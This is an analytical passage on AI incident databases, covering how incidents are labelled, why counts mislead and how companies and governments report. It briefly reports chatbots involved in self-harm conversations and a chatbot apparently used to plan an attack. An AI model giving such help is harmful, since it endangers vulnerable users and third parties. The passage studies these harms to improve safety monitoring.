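An experienced engineer would infer causes from similar cases, but these inferences can mislead anyone who later analyses the data. If an annotator guesses that one face recognition system used a convolutional network, and others follow that precedent, a researcher will find a strong link between face recognition and convolutional networks that the annotators partly created. Anyone looking for such links should start with the "known" labels.

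GMF has no fixed list of labels, so annotators can add a new one when a new technology appears. Older incidents won't have the new label unless somebody goes back to check them.

#### MIT

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a collection of risks that researchers have described, and its categories were designed for them. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation, divided into more than 20 subdomains.

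The classification fits incidents imperfectly. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, 958 of 988 incidents, or 97%, happened after deployment. Systems rarely harm anyone before they are in use, but with so many incidents in one category, readers learn almost nothing from the label.

The labels for cause and intent are also hard to interpret together. The software labelled 416 incidents as intentional but gave a human as the main cause in only 281. Even if all 281 were intentional, along with the eight incidents whose cause was "other", the software must have given AI as the main cause of at least 127 intentional incidents. Few of these can be cases of an AI deciding to do harm. More likely, the software often gave AI as the main cause when a person had used AI to make a fake video or run a scam. A reader who saw AI listed as the main cause of 699 incidents could easily underestimate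 how many involved people misusing it.

### How often people agree

If two careful people label the same incident differently, a trend in the labels may reflect only who did the labelling. Researchers therefore have people label the same cases separately and compare the results.

A simple percentage can be misleading here. If two people assigned the MIT timing labels at random, each using "after deployment" 97% of the time, they would still agree on about 94% of incidents. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

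κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two people agreed on 97% of incidents, and chance alone would produce 94% agreement, kappa would be (0.97 − 0.94) ÷ (1 − 0.94), or only 0.5. For labels with a natural order, such as severity, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

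In a test reported in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the AIID's reports on ten incidents and labelled the incidents separately. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 for the severity of harm, conventionally called "fair", and 0.56 for the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act, called "moderate". Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but a severity score from one reviewer is clearly unreliable.

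Agreement also varies between labels in the same taxonomy, so an average can hide a label that people apply inconsistently. Popchanovska and colleagues had two people label how organisations responded to AI failures. Their overall agreement was substantial, but kappa was only 0.17 for the label "protections against conflicts of interest".

CSET's two-person procedure should have produced similar evidence on a much larger scale, but the charts include no figure for how often the two annotators agreed.

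### Labelling by language model

Software can label thousands of incidents and relabel them when the categories change. Simon Mylius, who built the tool that applies the MIT taxonomies to the AIID, gives both as reasons for using it. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes two steps. A language model first summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns the MIT categories. It then rates the severity of ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, using only a structured list of the harms. Mylius withheld the original articles at this step because journalists' commentary had been distorting the ratings. The tool also saves a short reason for each decision so that people can look into mistakes.

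Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. A few ratings differed by much more, sometimes because the reports lacked detail or were contradictory. Mylius advised readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative.

The 2026 MIT study tested eight language models against the answers that its two reviewers agreed on after discussion. Several models did as well as the human baseline on severity, domain and cause. The models did much worse on the AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. The researchers then had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, study the errors and suggest clearer instructions. With those instructions, the model matched or exceeded the baseline on all five sets of labels.

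The model may do worse on new incidents than that result suggests, because the researchers tested the instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them. They plan to hold back a separate set to check this.

The baseline is also easier to reach than it sounds, because it measures how often the two reviewers agreed with each other, whereas the models were scored on agreement with the reviewers' final answers. If each reviewer was right 80% of the time and they never made the same mistake, they would agree on only about 64% of incidents. A model that was right 64% of the time would then meet the baseline despite being less accurate than either reviewer.

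Other studies have also had encouraging results. In Popchanovska's study, the model agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label how organisations made amends in 1,060 AIAAIC incidents. On a sample of 200, the model matched human labels for the action 87% of the time and for who was responsible 79% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues found a perfect kappa of 1.0 for one model–human pair but declined to rely on it because the labels might have leaked during rating.

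Language models seem good enough for a first pass, at least for labels that people can apply consistently. Clearer definitions might fix a severity scale on which two experts reach a kappa of 0.31, but better models will not, because there is no settled answer for them to match.

### One police officer, several sets of labels

Incident 1697 in the AIID, in which a police officer in Costa Mesa, California, used a licence-plate reader to track a woman, shows how the schemes differ in practice. The city has 46 Flock Safety cameras that photograph passing cars and read their plates, according to Voice of OC's *Will Costa Mesa Ditch License Plate Surveillance Cameras After Cop Stalking Scandal* (2026). The officer also contacted the woman thousands of times over nine months and drove past her house in violation of a restraining order. He pleaded guilty to misdemeanour charges, according to *Ex-Costa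 Mesa police officer accused of using Flock cameras* (April 2026), published by Ban the Cams, a campaign against such cameras.

In Neumann's symbols, the case would be *SPHI*, a security and privacy problem involving deliberate misuse by an insider. He might have added an "A" because the system let the officer run searches unrelated to his duties. The case would not get an "f" because nothing suggests that the cameras misread a plate. The obvious heading is "Law Enforcement Abuses, False Arrests, etc.", though the headings for privacy, security and motor-vehicle databases would also fit.

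The AIID's taxonomies would describe it differently:

| Taxonomy | Labels that fit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Law enforcement; intangible harm; a human makes the decisions | The harm must be directly linked to the AI's behaviour |
| GMF | "Unsafe Exposure or Access" | The technology itself did not fail |
| MIT causal | Human; intentional; after deployment | None |
| MIT domain | "Malicious Actors & Misuse" or "Privacy & Security" | Both fit, but the tool picks one |

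CSET's condition raises the same doubt as the AIID's test for AI involvement, because the officer also had another source, an ordinary police database called the California Law Enforcement Telecommunications System, which he searched.

MIT's subdomains are no easier to apply. One covers malicious surveillance, but only "at scale". Another covers using AI for personal advantage, such as through fraud or blackmail. A third, probably the closest, covers obtaining sensitive information about people without their consent. If the software chose that one, the case would count towards privacy but not misuse. Neumann could write both letters. The MIT researchers have suggested a similar approach for their own tool, scoring how relevant each category is instead of choosing one.

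McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, proposed a simpler division into accidents, security incidents (in which the AI system is the target) and misuse. McGregor also argued that misuse becomes a security incident if the system should have refused the request. By that reasoning, the officer's case is a security incident if the plate reader should have blocked the searches, and misuse if not. Neumann avoided the question by using "S" for both security and misuse.

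None of these labels would lead a reader straight to the many similar cases. The AI Incident Database also has incident 1690, in which a police lieutenant in Kansas used Flock's system to monitor his estranged wife, and *Incident 1595*, in which three deputies in Georgia allegedly misused plate-reader data. The OECD monitor's *Police Misuse of Flock AI License Plate Cameras* (2026) combines misconduct by officers in Georgia and California into one entry, which covers both personal searches and the tracking of protesters.

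A specialised database can use narrower labels. The Institute for Justice (2026), an American public-interest law firm, records plate-reader abuse by date, place, type of misuse and make of camera, so a reader can find every recorded case involving Flock cameras. But one type, "Non Law-Enforcement Use", includes both a Massachusetts officer who looked up a woman despite a restraining order between them and a Georgia deputy who ran searches on himself. The label describes the misuse well but doesn't indicate how much harm it did.

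### Choosing labels and changing them later

People use an archive for different reasons, so they need different labels. A city council deciding whether to keep its cameras needs incidents labeled by setting. A regulator comparing dangers needs them labeled by harm, and an engineer at Flock needs them labeled by cause, which here might be that nobody had to approve a search. A single list of categories cannot serve all three well. Neumann's 39 headings mix setting, harm and cause, which is why so many cases fit several headings. His symbols work better because an editor can record harm and cause separately.

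It therefore makes sense to record setting, harm and cause in separate fields, allow several labels in each, and leave the cause blank when nobody knows it. GMF's "potential" label is a good compromise when an expert has a plausible guess.

Any set of labels will eventually need changing. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". If editors add a category but apply it only to new cases, incidents of that kind will seem to have begun in the year they added it.

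The AIID still displays CSET's first taxonomy, although CSET has replaced it with a second. The first taxonomy included a scale for overall severity, with 46 incidents rated "negligible" and six rated "severe". An incident could count as severe even if people had only *nearly* died. Mylius's tool has since introduced a different scale that rates the severity of each type of harm separately. These severity ratings can't be combined into one trend unless someone rates the older incidents again.

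Language models have made relabelling old incidents much easier. The OECD is using them to relabel everything its monitor collected before November 2024, and MIT plans to reclassify the AIID's incidents with a newer model and better instructions. But the results also depend on the model. When the MIT researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94% of the time, while the least consistent model did so 69% of the time. A small rise in one category after relabelling could therefore come from changing the model or from running the same model again.

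Editors can limit the damage by keeping the old labels beside the new ones, with the date, the instructions and the name of the person or model that applied them. They also need to keep the original reports. Neumann's one-line summaries would be a poor basis for relabelling, but most cite an issue of RISKS or *Software Engineering Notes*, so a researcher can read the fuller account and apply categories that Neumann never thought of.

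## Drawing numbers from an incident archive

Once incidents have labels, anyone can count them, and readers soon treat the counts as measures of danger. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how quickly a loose statement can be taken for a finding. A post on the AI Incident Database's blog said that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline called the informal post a study: "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

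### What a count consists of

The number of incidents in an archive depends on three things:

recorded incidents = use × harm per use × share recorded

Mengesha and colleagues separate the same three factors. Use, which they call exposure, could mean miles driven or conversations held. To find out how dangerous a technology is, a researcher has to divide by the other two factors:

harm per use = recorded incidents ÷ (use × share recorded)

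An archive contains only the recorded incidents. Calculating an incident rate also requires knowing how much the systems were used, which companies seldom publish. The share of incidents that were recorded is usually unknown too, unless another source lists all the cases.

For example, suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, and one failure in 20 reaches the archive. The archive gains five incidents. If it gains 20 the next year, people may have used the chatbot four times as much, the chatbot may have become four times as dangerous, or journalists may have reported one failure in five. The chatbot could even have become safer, because the archive would also gain 20 incidents if people held 100 million conversations, one in 200,000 went badly wrong, and one failure in 25 reached the archive.

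If an archive records the same share of incidents each year, that unknown share cancels out when two years' counts are compared. Mengesha and colleagues therefore trust trends more than totals. For AI incidents, though, the share has probably been changing, since public attention and the databases' methods have both changed.

Percentages have a similar weakness. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference on workplace safety, points out that most computer failures injure nobody and that failures become public only when they are of general interest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of failures injure somebody, and that an archive records half of those but only 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 failures, it would record five with injuries and about 50 without. Failures with injuries would then make up about 9% of the archive, nine times their true share.

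The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran into both problems when it reviewed ten years of its own reporting on IT failures. Most of the failed projects in its collection were government projects, a bias that its staff acknowledge in *The Making of "Lessons From a Decade of IT Failures"*. The review, *Lessons from a Decade of IT Failures*, concluded that nobody could say whether failures had become more frequent, but that their combined consequences did seem worse. The second finding is only slightly safer than a claim about frequency, because journalists may have become better at noticing expensive failures.

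### Reading the growth of the AIID

The AIID has grown steadily, and the monthly additions have roughly doubled since late 2022:

| Date | Incidents in the AIID | Added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | More than 300 | – |
| May 2024 | 657 | About 20 |
| March 2025 | 962 | About 30 |
| October 2025 | 1,200 | About 35 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,460 | About 40 |

Researchers often use whatever the database holds when they download it. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) compared software developers' worries with 874 of the database's incidents. At 30 additions a month, the database would have reached that size around the start of 2025. A study using the spring 2026 version would have had two-thirds more incidents, even if AI had not become any more harmful.

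Recorded incidents per user have probably fallen, so the most obvious reading of the table, that AI is becoming more dangerous, is probably the one with the least support. Mengesha and colleagues note that general-purpose AI has reached billions of users since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so use must have grown much more than twofold. Either AI has become safer to use or the database is missing a larger share of the harm, and the count is not enough to tell which. Abraham and colleagues expect that, without a great deal of added context, people will conclude from incident reports that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

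Part of the growth also comes from old events. On 21 September 2026, the AI Incident Database's newest entries included the case of the Kansas police lieutenant, which the press had reported in 2022, and the case of a student who stabbed three children in Zurich in October 2024 and had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. A chart by date of entry would make both look like incidents from September 2026. A chart by date of event avoids this, but its last few months will always look too low because editors have not yet added all the cases from those months.

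The highest incident number on the home page that day was 1697, but the total may be lower because a number can go unused if editors merge or reject an entry. Readers can't tell from the incident numbers alone whether this has happened often. Going from 1,460 incidents in the spring to 1,697 in September would require 50 or 60 additions a month, which is fast but possible.

The database also numbers its reports. McGregor gave the total as 6,173 reports in mid-May 2026, up from 5,300 the previous October, or about 125 more a month. In September the newest report was number 7977. If that number matched the total, editors would have added about 1,800 reports in four months, more than three times the earlier pace. Gaps in the numbering are more likely. Incident numbers may have gaps too, so the safest approach is to treat 1,697 as an upper limit on the number of incidents and count the entries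 in a downloaded copy.

Even a correct total counts only entries, and one entry can cover many people. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID and found two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They then used a language model to estimate how many harmful conversations each entry described. The estimates totalled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 conversations must come from the three entries that described a general problem, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about numbers of users. Entries rose sixfold, but estimated harms rose at least five-thousandfold, mostly because OpenAI had published that figure.

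### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to choose between the rival interpretations. The analyst first writes a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period, then estimates harm and use separately for two periods. If there is no official source, such as a register of crashes, the estimates must come from partial sources or from experts. Recorded incidents set a minimum for the harm, provided that the allegations are true. If the experts' range is wider than a factor of 100, the analyst should call the question unclassifiable.

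Otherwise the trend gets one of four names. It is "escalating" if use and harm per use are both rising, "receding" if both are falling, "mitigating" if use is rising and harm per use is falling, and "concentrating" if use is falling and harm per use is rising. The name "mitigating" can mislead, because total harm can still rise. If use grows fivefold and harm per use falls by 40%, three times as many people get hurt.

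The method also shows how accurate the estimates need to be. Each estimate has an uncertainty factor. A factor of 3 on an estimate of 1,000 means the true value very probably lies between about 330 and 3,000. The change in harm per use depends on four such estimates, whose uncertainties compound. If all four have a factor of 3 and their errors are independent, harm per use has to change about ninefold before the analyst can be equally confident that it has changed at all. Few safety improvements are that large, so many questions about AI will remain unclassifiable until companies publish better figures on use.

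### Twelve years of infrastructure failures in RISKS

Researchers had the same trouble with a rising count from RISKS. In *Identification of sources of failures and their propagation in critical infrastructures*, Rahman, Beznosov and Marti (2009) analysed 347 infrastructure failures reported in the digest between 1994 and 2005. They studied where each failure began, how widely and for how long people felt its effects, whether it endangered the public, and how it spread between infrastructures. They were especially interested in communications and information technology because all the other infrastructures depend on them.

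The sociologist Charles Perrow summarised an earlier version of their results in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2008). He reported that finance had the most failures and that the rest were spread fairly evenly over the other sectors, which included water, electricity, transport and health care. Hardware faults, overloads and natural forces caused a quarter of the failures. Software caused the other three-quarters. These included attacks that faulty software had made possible, but most were unintentional.

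The number of failures rose over the period, with an extra peak in 2003 because of the Slammer internet worm. The average was 29 a year, but there were about 45 in 2004 and 62 in 2005. Perrow noted that North America was over-represented, and suggested that the increase might only mean that infrastructure was using more software.

Better reporting could also explain the increase. Perrow repeats an estimate that 80% of such failures never get reported. If that share stayed constant, the true numbers were five times the reported ones, but the trend was real. If the share reported instead rose from 10% to 20%, the count would have doubled without any increase in failures.

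One partial check would be to divide each year's count of infrastructure failures by the number of items Neumann published that year. If their share grew, a general increase in contributions could not explain the rise, though it might still reflect growing interest in infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The findings about how failures spread do not require a complete count, but they depend on which failures people noticed. A telephone fault that also closes an airport is much more likely to reach the newspapers than one that stays within the telephone company, so failures that spread are probably overrepresented in RISKS. The preprint *Identification of Sources of Failures and Their Propagation in Critical Infrastructures* (2006) describes how a research group at the University of British Columbia used real failures as a basis for realistic test scenarios of large disasters.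 This use avoids the problem because test scenarios don't have to be typical, only possible.

### Counting deaths related to computers

Many countries register nearly all deaths, so deaths look easier to count than failures, but someone still has to decide which ones to connect with a computer. Ko and colleagues, who used press stories to estimate 15,000 deaths, relied on journalists to make that connection. Donald MacKenzie gave the definition much more attention in his 1994 paper "Computer-related accidental death", and explored what a proper study of such deaths would have to include. The blogger yabrielus's Korean outline of the paper, *MacKenzie (1994), "Computer-related accidental death"* (2018), lists separate definitions of "death", "accidental", "computer" and "related".

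That may sound pedantic, but accidents that Perrow describes show why the words need defining:

- The pilot of a Korean airliner set his course by compass instead of by inertial guidance and drifted into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot the plane down. The navigation error was an accident, but the shooting was not.
- An American soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates of a target into a handheld satellite positioning device, changed its battery and pressed fire. The device had reset itself to his own position, and he and most of his platoon died. A researcher has to decide whether a device like that is a computer.
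- In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A tiny rounding error in the Patriot's software had accumulated over more than 100 hours of continuous running. The software didn't kill anyone, but the soldiers might have lived if it had worked.

Counting deaths also requires deciding how long after the accident a victim can die and still be included. This matters for radiation overdoses, whose effects can take months to develop in patients who were already seriously ill.

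MacKenzie then grouped the deaths by cause into physical causes, software error and human-computer interaction. He divided the last group by setting: medicine, the military, aviation, and robots and other automated industrial plant. The Patriot failure began with a software error, but Perrow calls it a management failure because the users had received a warning and could have cleared the error by restarting the system, which took a minute. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack. In a count of rare events, moving the 28 Patriot deaths from one group to another can change the percentages considerably.

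MacKenzie concluded that design faults alone had seldom caused a fatal accident, and that several causes usually combined. This finding matters because governments were then concentrating on the software. *Knowing Machines* describes how a British advisory council called in 1986 for mathematical proof of computer systems whose failure could kill more than ten people. In 1991 a British defence standard required formal proof for the programs most crucial to safety. Proving that a program meets its specification would not prevent accidents in which a soldier misunderstands a device or a missile crew fails to restart a computer.

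MacKenzie thought his data were inadequate for judging how safe computers were, and argued for systematic collection. He also pointed out that computers make people safer in many settings, for example by automating industrial work. A count of computer-related deaths excludes the deaths that computers prevented, so even a complete count could not show whether computers had made people safer overall.

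A low death count can also mislead if caution has kept it low, because treating it as proof of safety could weaken that caution. MacKenzie argued that people who believe computers are dangerous may make them safer, and that believing they are safe may have the opposite effect.

### Estimating how many incidents nobody recorded

When two lists cover the same kind of incident, their overlap gives a rough idea of how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

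Suppose that one database has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 60 are in both. (These numbers are invented.) The first database contains 60 of the second one's 300 incidents, or 20%. If it contains 20% of all incidents too, then its 400 incidents are a fifth of the total:

400 × 300 ÷ 60 = 2,000

The two databases have 640 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies that both have missed another 1,360.

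This works only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Databases that rely on the same press break that condition. Suppose that 2,000 incidents happened but newspapers covered only 1,000 of them. If one database picks 400 of the covered incidents at random and another picks 300, they will share about 120. The formula then gives 400 × 300 ÷ 120 = 1,000, which is the number of incidents the newspapers covered and only half the number that happened.

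In practice the estimate would be even lower, because both databases are likely to include the most famous stories. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 stories appear in both databases because they are so prominent, and that the rest of each list is a random selection from the other 800. The lists will then share about 225 stories, and the formula will give an estimate of only 533. The AIID and the OECD monitor both depend on news coverage, so an estimate based on their overlap would probably be far too low. Copying between databases, as when AIAAIC submits its cases to the AIID, lowers the estimate further.

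Other mistakes push the estimate up. If a researcher does not recognise that two differently worded entries describe the same event, the overlap looks too small. Missing 20 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example would raise the estimate from 2,000 to 3,000. Different definitions of an incident have the same effect, because a near miss in the AIID cannot match anything on the OECD's list of incidents. A researcher should apply one definition to both lists and check the matches by hand before using the formula.

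It would be better to compare a press-based database with records that don't come from the press, such as insurance claims, hospital records or official crash reports. Few such records exist for AI. One exception is a set of collision reports on self-driving cars in California.

### Monitoring AI incidents like a disease

Health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports. During the COVID-19 pandemic they could not count every infection, but governments still had to decide what to do, so many classified the epidemic by phase. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for each type of AI incident:

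1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has reported a case, which doesn't prove that there have been none.
2. Rare occurrence: a few cases have appeared.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents are growing faster than use.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm.
6. Rare and mitigated: safeguards are working, and incidents are few and mild.

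Each phase suggests a different response. Governments might only watch a rare type of incident, but they should investigate one that is expanding rapidly.

To identify the phase, Abraham and colleagues start with the AIID's incidents and make three adjustments. They first allow for late reports, a technique called nowcasting. For example, if editors usually learn of 60% of incidents within three months, 30 incidents recorded in that time suggest that about 50 happened. The researchers then divide by a measure of use and adjust for changes in public attention with Google search data. The phase depends on whether the result is high or low for that type of incident, and whether it is rising. Because "high" is relative to that type's average, the phases cannot show whether deepfakes do more harm than self-driving cars.

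The method was tested on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing these cars to report collisions within ten days and miles driven each year. These records give a fuller count and a denominator. The AIID had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. Cases took an average of 170 days to reach the database.

The AIID did badly. From January 2019 its monthly counts had almost no relation to the collision reports (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). Shifting the dates to allow for slow reporting helped very little. The phases based on the AIID agreed with those based on the collision reports in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.062. (Abraham and colleagues count 85 months in this comparison, but the dates they give cover 74.)

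The comparison is slightly unfair to the AIID. It had no incidents in 54% of those months, which automatically put them in the first phase. The collision reports never produced that phase, so the two sources could not have agreed in those months. In the remaining 39 months, the phases still matched only 13 times. The two sources also measure different things, because companies must report minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, and that difference is the reason to be wary of using press reports to track safety.

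The number of self-driving car incidents was flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles driven appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the cars were not becoming more dangerous and that growing use explained the number of incidents. The evidence for a decline is weaker than they suggest, because random variation would produce a slope at least that steep about 27% of the time even if the rate had not changed (p = 0.274). The data are consistent with either safer cars or no improvement. In a talk in May 2026, McGregor used self-driving cars "getting safer on a per-mile basis" as an example of what the databases could help to show. This test does not support that claim, though better evidence may.

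Since the statistics had failed, Abraham and colleagues read the AIID's reports themselves. They left out Teslas, because a human was supervising them, and concentrated on California. The three turning points they identified were Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They report that they found two of the most important changes in the collision record this way, probably those of December 2021 and August 2023, which came six months before Cruise's arrival and two months before its withdrawal.

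This result is encouraging, but the test was weak. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the number of incidents mainly reflect changes in miles driven. That assumption is reasonable, but whether the cars are becoming more dangerous is the question a safety monitor is supposed to answer. A better test would be to give the AIID's reports to outside experts who had never seen the collision record, then score their answers against that record.

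The second case, deepfakes, has no official record to compare with. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Because nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, the researchers used GitHub stars on eight open-source deepfake tools as a proxy for use, giving older stars less weight. After the adjustments, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for all 43 remaining months. The unadjusted count did not surge until 2023. The result held when they changed how quickly older stars lost weight and several other settings.

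That makes the result stable, but GitHub stars are still a poor measure of use. They show how many programmers liked a tool and don't count people who make fake images with a commercial app. If such apps spread quickly after 2022, the method would have underestimated use and counted some of the growth in use as a rise in risk, an error that trying different weights for the same stars cannot reveal.

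The name of the phase also depended on judgement. Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes since March 2022 counted as "endemic and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues changed this to "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk in a lasting way. They were probably right, but the choice did not come from the data, and the two names call for different government responses. In a later conference abstract, Abraham, Chen and colleagues describe the framework's contribution as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it".

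## Getting companies and governments to report

Better statistics cannot reveal a failure that nobody outside the company has heard of. The people who know most about a failure usually work for the organisation responsible for it, and no volunteer archive has been able to make them disclose it. Neumann could only ask readers of the RISKS Digest for cases. When the maker of the Therac-25 told a hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries, no archive could have demanded the company's files.

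Aviation and computer security get far more information from insiders and experts, and most proposals for AI reporting borrow from one or the other.

### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

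The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of mistakes they have made or close calls they have seen. Analysts read each account, phone the sender if they need more detail, and return the part of the form with the sender's name. They then remove other identifying details and add selected reports to a public database. In exchange, the FAA generally does not fine or suspend people for unintentional violations they report within ten days.

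The promise does not cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, can demand evidence and publishes its findings. Federal law keeps the Board's conclusions out of suits for damages, so investigators can name a cause without deciding who pays. Passengers' families can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

People have sent NASA more than two million aviation safety reports. Getting those reports required a recipient people trusted, a benefit for those who reported, and paid staff to read the reports. It also helps that pilots are on board the aircraft themselves, so they have an obvious interest in learning about other pilots' mistakes.

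AI has no close equivalent to NASA's reporting system, which gets most of its reports from individuals. Most AI proposals ask companies to report instead. Engineers at AI companies have no licence to protect and mainly fear their employers, so immunity from a regulator is worth little to them. RISKS also relied on individuals, but Neumann refused anonymous mail and could not protect contributors, so employees with damaging stories had good reason to keep quiet.

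### Coordinated disclosure of security flaws

Security researchers mostly report flaws in other people's products. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and the two agree on a date to publish it, often 90 days later, so that the maker has time to fix it. The flaw also gets a CVE number, so that anyone who runs the product can look it up. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.

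The publication date gives the researcher some leverage, because the flaw will become public even if the maker does nothing. The arrangement also depends on the maker being able to reproduce and fix the flaw, and on the researcher being able to look for it without being sued.

AI researchers often lack that legal protection. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) says that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems do not report them, or tell only one developer when other companies' systems have the same flaw. It summarises a paper by 34 authors that proposes a standard report form, legal wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research, and rewards for finding flaws. That paper also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to every affected company.

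This should work well for a trick that defeats the safeguards of several chatbots, since any developer can try it. It works less well for bad medical advice. A chatbot may give the advice in one conversation out of a thousand, and retraining may make it rarer without eliminating it, so there is no clear point at which the flaw is fixed. Outside researchers also cannot test systems they have no access to, such as a bank's credit-scoring model or an agent that a laboratory is still testing.

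### Why companies and governments stayed out of the AIID

McGregor, the AIID's founder, expected companies and governments to build their own databases and share what they collected. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped, and he blames the law for much of it.

A company that records AI incidents is writing down harm. Anyone who sues it for damages has to prove harm, and can request those records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The more honest and detailed the records are, the more they help the plaintiff. So the companies best able to explain AI failures have the strongest reasons not to write the explanations down. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while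 roughly 2,000 similar suits were pending. He adds that many companies do keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm.

Collecting reports of harm is politically harder for governments than collecting security flaws. Companies and the public both expect to benefit when an agency collects flaws, but reports of harm may help people sue powerful companies. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which subjects products to scrutiny that software has never had, had to fight for its authority to publish product hazards, and that authority is still contested.

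McGregor therefore advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He advises governments to begin with AI *security* incidents, clearly label the data as security incidents, and broaden the collection once they have the staff and experience.

The legal explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The verdict shows that technology companies face more liability, but not that this led any company to decide against keeping records. Companies could also be staying away because they dislike bad publicity, or because the AIID offers them nothing in return for their time.

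The political claim has a partial counterexample. Legislators in every American state have passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked, even though these laws increase companies' liability and the notices often lead to lawsuits. But data breaches are a security problem, so the example also fits McGregor's view that security is the easier place to start.

His advice to companies has a drawback. If the lessons stay inside one company, that company may stop repeating its own mistakes, but its competitors learn nothing, which defeats the original purpose of the AIID. Starting with security would also delay the reporting of many cases that the press already misses, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises the wrong postcodes without anyone having attacked it.

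### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must already tell investors about anything "material", including bad news, in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) checked how many AI incidents appear in these filings.

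They started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and looked for those in which a developer or deployer was, or belonged to, an American company listed in the United States. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies. For each one they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months, and recorded the most specific thing they found:

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
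|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language covered both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. Most of the incidents that did appear had cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company whose pricing software had led it to overpay for houses, reported a loss of about $304 million. General Motors reported $478 million for its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise.

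Chincholikar and Chawla are careful not to accuse anyone of breaking the law, and their sample supports that caution. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and the researchers rated the harm in 215 as limited. An error that badly affects one user is unlikely to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. The researchers also did not search press releases or company blogs, where a company might have discussed an incident.

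They may have missed a few disclosures too. To check, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed, and found no mistakes. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%, which would mean about 20 missed disclosures, three times as many as the seven they found. Even then, about 90% of the incidents would remain undisclosed.

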